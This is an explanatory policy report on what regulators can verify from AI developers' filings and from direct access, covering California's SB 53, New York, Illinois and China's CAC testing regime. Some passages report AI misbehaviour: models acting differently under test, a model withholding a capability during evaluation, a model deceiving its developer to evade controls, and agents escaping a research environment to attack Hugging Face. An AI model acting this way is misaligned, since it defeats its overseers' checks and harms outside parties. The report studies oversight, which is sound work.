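# What regulators can verify about AI models from developer filings and from direct access

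## What developers tell regulators and what it means to check it

Governments can learn about an AI model in two ways. They can require the developer, the company that trains the model, to provide written information, or they can send officials or appointed experts to examine the model and the company directly. A filing is any document that a developer must by law submit to an authority or publish. This report mainly covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products.

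The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard, test and deploy most of the leading models, especially those used only in-house. Lawmakers have mostly responded by having developers assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in places such as India, Kenya and Nigeria. Ninety provide for self-assessment, thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some do both.

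### How a model is made, and the records that leaves

A general-purpose model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each node in a network passes signals to the next. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights when it gets an example wrong.

To build a model, a developer's staff and contractors first gather text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and try to filter out harmful or infringing material. The developer then has, or should have, a list of sources, the rules for excluding material, and the dataset itself. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces configuration files, logs, a record of the computing power used, and checkpoints, which are copies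 of the weights saved during training. In post-training, staff make the raw model usable by giving it worked examples, rewarding the answers they want and penalising those they don't. They run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the results. The developer therefore ends up with many versions of the model, and with test questions, scoring rules, transcripts and internal reports for many of them.

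Serving means running the finished weights on computers so that people can use them through an app or an API, an interface that lets outsiders send inputs and receive outputs. Users rarely interact with the model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers add a system prompt (standing instructions), filters on inputs and outputs, and sometimes a router that sends a request to one model or another.

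Running a model for users also produces logs and configuration records, but the evidence most closely tied to a single answer is soon lost. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the network's internal activity and the exact text assembled as the model's input for each request exist only briefly, and that operators rarely store them. Developers also update deployed systems without notice, after which an outsider may be unable to repeat an earlier test. The developer holds nearly all the evidence that survives.

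### A filing with four claims

Suppose that a developer called Tarnfield releases a model called Tarnfield-2 and sends an authority a filing. Tarnfield is an invention, and its filing follows no particular country's form. It contains a signed statement, meaning a formal assurance with legal consequences if it is false, of four claims:

1. *Identity.* The model that Tarnfield serves to the public is the model that it tested.
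2. *Data.* The training data excluded pirated books.
3. *Testing.* In a test of dangerous capabilities, here the ability to carry out cyberattacks, Tarnfield-2 scored below the threshold at which the company has promised extra safeguards.
4. *Refusal.* The model refuses 99% of harmful requests.

These claims are too loose to check as they stand, though they read like plain facts. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) hold that a claim about a system's robustness must specify what is being assessed, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions, and the pass mark. This is a good test for filings too. Tarnfield's refusal claim gives a pass mark but little else. It doesn't specify which requests are tested, in which languages, who decides what counts as a refusal, or whether the requests go to the bare model or to the finished app.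 That last choice can change the result. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests on claude.ai.

The word "model" in the identity claim is also ambiguous. Anthropic released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields, and as Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. Outside testers of Fable 5 found that some of their requests had gone to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A developer in that position has to specify in its filing whether "the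 model" means the weights, the filtered product or the pair of models behind that product. Otherwise an inspector could confirm the claim under one meaning when it is false under another. For the same reason, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would limit any finding to a defined boundary rather than extend it to a developer or a model family in general.

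### Four strengths of checking

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. Officials can say they have "checked" a filing, but checks vary widely in how strongly they confirm its claims.

The weakest check is for completeness. An official confirms that Tarnfield's entry on refusals has a percentage, a description of the test and a signature. This catches omissions and gives the authority a text to hold the company to later, but it doesn't establish that the 99% figure is true. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) distinguishes a document's integrity, which cryptography can guarantee, from its truthfulness, which requires outside validation, and warns of paperwork that is "formally complete but substantively unreliable". Such paperwork may still satisfy the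 law. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, separate legal sufficiency from the feasibility of verification, since a company can satisfy a statute with its own attestation while an independent party has no way to test the underlying claim.

A consistency check tests whether the document agrees with itself and with public facts. An official can compare the data claim, for example, with the list of sources elsewhere in the filing, research papers by Tarnfield's staff, and documents from any lawsuit. If an engineer has described training on a well-known pirate library, the claim is in serious doubt, and the official can find this out without access to the model. The check takes little effort and catches careless companies and some dishonest ones, but it won't catch a developer that gives the same false account everywhere.

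Reproduction means that someone else gets the same result. For the testing claim, an outside team would run the cyberattack test on the same version of Tarnfield-2, with the same questions and settings, and see whether the score again falls below the threshold. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose sloppy practice and cherry-picking. But the team depends on Tarnfield for the right version of the model, and it repeats any flaws in the original test. If the original testers did a poor job of drawing out the model's abilities, a faithful repetition will produce the same misleadingly low score.

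The strongest check rules out deception by the developer, which is much harder than reproduction. For the identity claim, suppose that Tarnfield meant to mislead and served the public a different model from the one it tested. A comparison at a time agreed in advance would establish little. The authority would need evidence that Tarnfield could not have arranged, from inspections without notice, logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and a full account of the company's computing power to rule out undeclared models. Brundage and colleagues put this kind of check at the top of a four-step scale of assurance and, in January 2026, judged it infeasible. Even their design leaves some risk from methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of.

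Not every claim needs the strongest check. Inspectors cost money and take up staff time, and *Key Institutional Considerations* accepts that a developer's own testing is sometimes enough. But the authority should report which of the four checks it made, because "verified" on a public register could describe any of them.

### What an inspector can reach

How strong a check can be depends a good deal on what the developer lets the inspector see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out terms for different levels of access, which later writers have adopted and adjusted.

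*Black-box access* is the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. With it, an inspector can observe an actual failure, which no document can show, for example by typing a harmful request and seeing Tarnfield-2 comply. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can show that failures exist but cannot guarantee, without further assumptions, that there are none.

*Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output or the reasoning text that many models produce before they answer. If Tarnfield-2 gets a hacking question wrong, the inspector cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model was unable to solve the problem or declined to. The reasoning text may show that it worked out the attack and then withheld it, in which case the low score in the testing claim does not show that the model is unable to carry out such attacks.

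*White-box access* is full access to a network's weights, architecture and internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor can find instances of pandering by talking to the model. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether a simple classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones using only the network's internal activity. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way than any number of conversations in which it doesn't pander. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

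*Outside-the-box access* covers what surrounds the model: code, training data, test logs, internal records and staff. It is a separate kind of access rather than a deeper level of access to the model, so an inspector can have either this or the weights without the other. Checking the data claim depends on it, because an inspector with every number in Tarnfield-2 would still lack the list of books used in training.

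Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. They compare access to the weights to also being able to inspect every component. On that analogy, outside-the-box access is like being able to read the factory's purchase records and the engineers' test notes.

Researchers define the access labels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count reasoning text as black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box, the usage followed above. Permission to fine-tune a model (train it further on the inspector's own data) is white-box access for Casper and colleagues, partly grey-box for Charnock and colleagues, and outside-the-box for Brundage and colleagues. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write about investigations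 after an incident, use "grey-box" to mean access to server logs and deployment records without the weights. A report of "grey-box access" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the company handed over.

### Past conduct, present behaviour, future behaviour

More access to the model does not always help in checking Tarnfield's claims, because the data claim and the testing claim are about what the company did in the past. Checking them requires records made at the time, the dataset, and the people who were there. Examining the finished model is a poor substitute because, as Cen and Alur observe, it gives no insight into the developer's process and reasoning. But the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the other choices made in training, so an inspector could not learn from even perfect data records how often Tarnfield-2 refuses requests.

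An authority can test what a model does now, but the conclusion depends partly on who carries the burden of proof. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose an authority draws 100 harmful requests at random from an agreed pool and Tarnfield-2 complies with three, for an observed refusal rate of 97%. A model whose true rate was exactly 99% would comply with three or more about 8% of the time. If the authority presumes the 99% claim is true and accepts only a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it, this result isn't enough to reject the claim. If Tarnfield carries the burden instead, three failures are far too many. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 99%, the company would need at least 299 refusals without a failure.

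Even a clean run covers only one pool of requests and one version of the system. Most readers of the filing will take "refuses 99% of harmful requests" as a statement about next month, when users will send requests that were not in the pool and Tarnfield may have relaxed a filter or connected a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call such changes to the system "configuration drift", and want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The model itself may also behave differently in testing than in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, and that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. A claim about future behaviour therefore needs a reason to think that today's results will carry over, and monitoring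 that would show if they stopped doing so.

The three largest regimes emphasize different kinds of evidence. In the United States, reporting laws such as California's SB 53 rely mainly on what developers disclose. China's filing system, run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), requires a service to be tested before its release. The European Union's AI Act starts with documents, but the authority can demand access to the model if needed.

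## Relying on filings: the American reporting laws

The first American requirement to report on the largest AI models was federal. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps performed during training. Companies had to tell the federal government about current and planned training runs, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

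By then California was working on a law of its own. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required third-party audits (Tran, *Governing Frontier AI*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener then expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow their advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In its analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, the Assembly's privacy committee called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047's.

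### The case for filings

The expert group based its advice on the principle of "trust but verify", and Wiener's office repeated the phrase in its July 2025 announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Scott Singer and a dozen co-writers explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. Requiring disclosure eases this dilemma because it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which have much of the expertise, and gives legislators evidence for their next law. John Bailey argues similarly in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

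Filings are also cheap. The state needs a web portal, a few people to read the filings, and lawyers for the occasional lawsuit. A developer that already publishes a safety report with each model can use that report to comply. California stores summaries and never holds the weights, so a theft would do much less damage than one from an agency that stored copies of several companies' models, which would also be an obvious target.

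Supporters expect the law to deter lying by making it risky, rather than by helping officials detect lies as they read. Before SB 53, a company's safety policy was a voluntary promise, and breaking it led to some embarrassment. Now a large developer can be fined for breaking its own policy or making a false statement about it. A false statement about a test also usually requires several people to keep quiet, and the law protects some of them if they go to the authorities. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls whistleblower protections and public disclosure "key instruments to increase transparency".

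Some developers support these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, supports the state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". In August 2026 it went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The companies' support is good evidence that the reporting burden is manageable, but it does little to show whether the filings are true.

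### What SB 53 requires, and what officials can confirm

SB 53 does not give the attorney general or the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) the power to demand a model or its test logs for any of the duties described below. The attorney general has a general power, older than SB 53, to subpoena documents in an investigation, including test logs. But the attorney general needs some reason to open an investigation, and the filings may not provide one.

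The law applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Officials can check revenue against a company's accounts, but they have no comparable source for computing power, since a developer need not register or state how much it used. They might never notice a company that did not disclose a very large training run. The legislature recognized this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in a yearly review of these definitions, how far outsiders can verify who is covered.

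Suppose Tarnfield is a large frontier developer. Its first duty is to publish a framework, a document describing how it manages "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards required at those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

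An official can confirm from the framework that Tarnfield has addressed all ten topics. The official can also compare versions, because Tarnfield must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. But the official can't tell from the document whether staff follow it. Tarnfield also chooses its own thresholds and wording, so it has a reason to promise little or be vague.

The second document is a transparency report, which Tarnfield must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. An official can easily confirm the basic facts by opening the product. For the cyberattack score, the official can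 confirm that Tarnfield reported a result and that it is consistent with the safeguards Tarnfield applied under its framework. The official could also ask an outside evaluator named in the report about its part. But the law requires only summaries, so the official does not see the questions or the transcripts. Tarnfield does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house.

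The law has a separate, confidential channel for reporting on in-house use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, Tarnfield must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES can notice if a summary is late or contradicts the last one, but it can't tell whether the assessment was any good. Because the summaries are confidential, the journalists, researchers and rival engineers who might spot a false statement in a public document never see them.

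Incident reports also go to Cal OES, within 15 days of the developer's discovering a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, as defined above, leads to actual harm.
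- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The report only has to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Officials can compare the report with police or hospital records if people outside the company were harmed, but if a model deceived its developer in a research environment, the developer may be the only source. Officials also have to rely on the developer to check whether it met the 15-day deadline, which runs from a discovery that only the company can date. Members of the public can submit reports too, through a portal that Cal OES describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review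 the developers' reports and may review the public's.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, so far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. An official can therefore see that something is missing but can't judge whether the redaction was justified. The five-year rule is useful because the full text will still exist if it is subpoenaed in that time. SB 53 has no similar rule for test logs, so a company could delete them long before anyone asked for them.

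The ban on false statements applies to all of these filings. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a false statement, a late or missing document, an unreported incident or a breach of its framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so one that makes a banned statement breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

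These rules cover Tarnfield's four claims to different degrees. The testing claim belongs in the transparency report. The identity claim isn't a required entry, but if Tarnfield offers it as an assurance that the tested safeguards are the ones in use, a lie would probably count as a misleading statement about its management of risk. The ban on such statements covers the refusal claim only to the extent that the harmful requests concern catastrophes. SB 53 doesn't cover the data claim, but a separate California law, AB 2013, deals with training data.

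### New York, Illinois and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a stricter version, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amended act closely follows SB 53. It has the same thresholds and also requires both a published framework and transparency reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. New York, like California, exempts the reports from its public records law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's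 *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The more important difference for verification is that large developers must register with the state. New York will have a list of the companies that admit to being covered, and officials can ask why a company is missing from it. The state has only begun to hire people for this work. Its new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

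Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the Illinois act, SB 315, requires one for large developers, and that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. The firm also presents an anonymous internal reporting process as an Illinois advance on California, but California's SB 53 already requires one, including monthly updates to the employee who made the report. The audit requirement is the main change from the earlier laws, and from 2027 the audits will begin to show what an outsider adds to a filing.

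Federal action could still override all three laws. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government "has actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. By early December 2026 Congress had several bills on frontier AI before it but had passed no law overriding the three state laws. In a client alert updated in August, KPMG (2026) still treated a challenge as possible. SB 53 allows Cal OES to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, but KPMG thought it unclear whether this option would lower the risk of a challenge.

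### The first year of SB 53

The first public accusation under the law came from outsiders who had read published documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's framework with the release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". On the company's reading, the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods.

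This is the kind of consistency check the law's supporters hoped for, and it cost the state nothing. But it stalled quickly because the two sides disagreed about the meaning of a promise that OpenAI itself had written.

Incident reporting ran into a different problem, which was the high threshold for what must be reported. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. This is understandable, because under the statute a break-in that kills or injures nobody and does no more than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model also deceived its own developer in a sufficiently alarming way. A developer could therefore comply fully without telling Cal OES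 about an event that most people would expect it to hear about.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November, and the caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

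As of early December 2026, no penalties under SB 53 were publicly known. The public also did not know how many reports Cal OES had received or how many employees had contacted the attorney general. Both offices must publish anonymised totals every year, starting on 1 January 2027.

### Penalties work only on lies that someone can discover

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". It says enforcement has to wait for media reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report describes "trust but verify" as an approach that empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The group's reading of the statute is more accurate on this point, because although Cal OES can review incident reports and the attorney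 general can sue, SB 53 gives neither of them a new way to find out whether a statement is true.

Suppose that Tarnfield-2 scored above the danger threshold, and that adding the promised safeguards would delay its release and cost the company $20 million. Tarnfield could avoid that cost by reporting a lower score. If the chance of discovery is 5% and the state treats the lie as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is at most $50,000. At that chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to outweigh the gain. The attorney general might count several violations, but even if discovery were certain, five maximum fines would cost Tarnfield only $5 million.

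The fine therefore does little to deter a company of this size. A supporter of SB 53 can answer that the fine was never the main penalty, because a company caught lying about a dangerous model would also face lawsuits under other laws, lose customers and probably face stricter legislation. For a company that depends on public trust, those losses could easily exceed $20 million. But the company would suffer them only if the lie were discovered, so the case for filings depends mostly on how likely discovery is. A lie might be discovered without an inspector in three ways.

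Whistleblowers are the most promising way to catch a false filing, because they have already seen the evidence that the state can't reach. Suppose each employee who knows of a false score has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If three people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 6%. If thirty know, it is about 45%. Real colleagues share loyalties, stock options and fears, so their decisions aren't independent, and the true figure for a large group may be much lower. Still, a company takes a greater risk if its lie requires the cooperation of a whole testing team rather than just three executives.

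SB 53 raises these odds for some employees. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to stop them from doing so. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. However, these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The protections cover the engineer who ran Tarnfield's cyberattack test but almost certainly not the one who downloaded the pirated books, who would have to rely on California's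 general whistleblower law.

Even a brave and well-protected employee can report only what someone at the company knows. If Tarnfield's testers did an honest but poor job, there is no lie for an employee to expose, and the good-faith exemption probably protects the company as well. The Hugging Face attack is a real example of a company not knowing about a serious problem. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

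Litigation can force out documents that no filing contains. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Yet he also says that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes the suit as being as much about obstruction as about safety. If the allegation is true, an attorney general with subpoena power and a publicly known incident to investigate still couldn't get a full list of similar incidents within about two months. A court may yet order OpenAI to hand over more. A less visible falsehood, such as a misreported test score, might never be investigated.

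Other states can add pressure. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI under consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These laws give states more ways to act, but the coalition's demand, like Bonta's suit, came in response to an attack that was already public.

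Officials can compare developers' reports without an informant or an incident. If four companies report that their latest models can carry out serious cyberattacks, and Tarnfield reports that a model of similar size and general ability can't, officials have a reason to ask questions. This method would work better if developers used the same tests and thresholds, which SB 53 leaves to each company, and if states pooled their confidential reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes pooling them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Pooling would help officials find a company whose figures differ from the others. It wouldn't help if every developer tested too gently, because all the scores would be too low and none would stand out.

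## Testing the service before release: China's filing system

In China, officials who doubt a company's account of its chatbot can log in and test it with questions before the company releases it to the public. California's SB 53 gives officials no comparable power. The Chinese system developed from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures require a security assessment and a filing from any public service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers almost every public chatbot and image generator.

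### The case for trying the product first

Suppose Tarnfield wants to offer Tarnfield-2 in China and reports that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests. An official with a test account can send it 300 such requests. If the model complies with 30, the official learns, without a whistleblower, a subpoena or a public incident, that the 99% figure doesn't hold for those requests.

A failed test also loses Tarnfield revenue sooner than it would under SB 53, because Tarnfield can't open its service in China until officials accept the filing. Tarnfield also carries the burden of proof, since it has to satisfy the officials, who don't have to prove anything to a court.

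In a 2026 commentary, Compliance Week praised China for publishing its rules for releasing AI services and contrasted this with American practice. That June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners at the US government's request. It released the model broadly on 9 July, and a White House official said the company had not needed permission. A company entering the Chinese market can read the pass marks in advance, but not the officials' questions.

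Researchers outside China told The Wall Street Journal that Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less tendency to steer people toward self-harm (Woo, 2025, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*). It is hard to say how much of this is due to testing, because much of the Chinese text the models learn from comes from an already censored internet.

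### The algorithm registry of 2022

This testing is separate from an older system, the algorithm registry, though accounts of Chinese AI rules often confuse the two. The CAC created the registry in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos or search results a user sees. A company had to report its name, the algorithm's type and use, and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service, so the public could be using an algorithm before officials knew about it. In January 2023 a regulation extended the duty to software that generates text, images or voices. It covers both firms that offer such services and firms that supply the technology, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide to China's AI rules. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for its business products.

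Sheehan and Du examined the first thirty entries that the CAC made public and found that they revealed almost nothing (*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, 2022). The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media site, describes a sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient", a formula an outsider could have guessed. The CAC collects more than it publishes. Screenshots in the registry's user manual show that companies must name each dataset used for training, give its source, state whether the inputs include biometric or personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials received the algorithms or the underlying code.

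Registration still takes some work. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a 2023 guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes three steps, in which the company submits information about itself, then its algorithm, then its product. The CAC has thirty working days to finish, but the firm's lawyers had seen registrations take more than two months because of revisions and resubmissions. These revisions were to paperwork, though, and the officials may not have understood all of it. At one meeting, employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to explain their algorithms to the CAC using metaphors and simplified language.

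### How a service gets through the generative AI filing

The Interim Measures required companies to carry out a security assessment and use the existing registry. But the CAC built a separate, more demanding procedure for public generative AI services and kept the registry alongside it. Both were still running in 2026. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the result "dual filing", in which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the CAC office in its province.

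*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. Bit Wise read the official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other and said the procedure kept changing.

On this account, Tarnfield would register its algorithm first and then prepare five main documents for the generative AI filing:

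1. *A security self-assessment report*, in which the company describes its own checks and their results.
2. *A service agreement* with its users.
3. *Data-annotation rules*, the instructions for the people who label training examples.
4. *A list of blocked keywords*, which the company uses to filter what goes into and comes out of the model.
5. *A set of test questions*, which the company uses to check the model's answers.

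Tarnfield would then create test accounts for the provincial CAC. Officials, or testers working for them, try the service and tell the company what they dislike. The company fine-tunes the model and resubmits it until the CAC is satisfied. The provincial office then announces the filing, and the central CAC adds the service to a national list. The CAC doesn't publish a list of services that are stuck in correction or whose developers have given up.

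The 2024 interviews are the main source for the test accounts and the rounds of correction, and later reports support the general picture. Woo wrote in December 2025 that chatbots must pass an ideological test before going public, and that specialised agencies had sprung up to help companies pass it. In February 2026 Beijing officials said that they now gave companies one-on-one guidance, which had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Such help is sensible if the aim is to improve products, but it makes a pass weaker evidence of how a model behaves on questions the company did not prepare it for.

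Reports also disagree about how much companies have to prepare. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal put the number of test questions at 20,000 to 70,000, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*). About half of the questions to be refused concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Woo's December 2025 report describes a test of 2,000 questions, which is also the minimum size of the main question bank in the national standard. The CAC may have relaxed its demands, or the earlier figure may describe everything companies prepared and the later one only the test itself.

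### The standard's sample sizes and pass marks

In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, but this one expressly supports the filing system, so a company that ignores it takes a risk.

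The standard lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, including subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice. An item of data or an answer passes if it contains none of the relevant risks.

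| Material | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable |
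| Questions the model should refuse | 300 test questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 test questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A company must also check each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must then filter all the remaining data.

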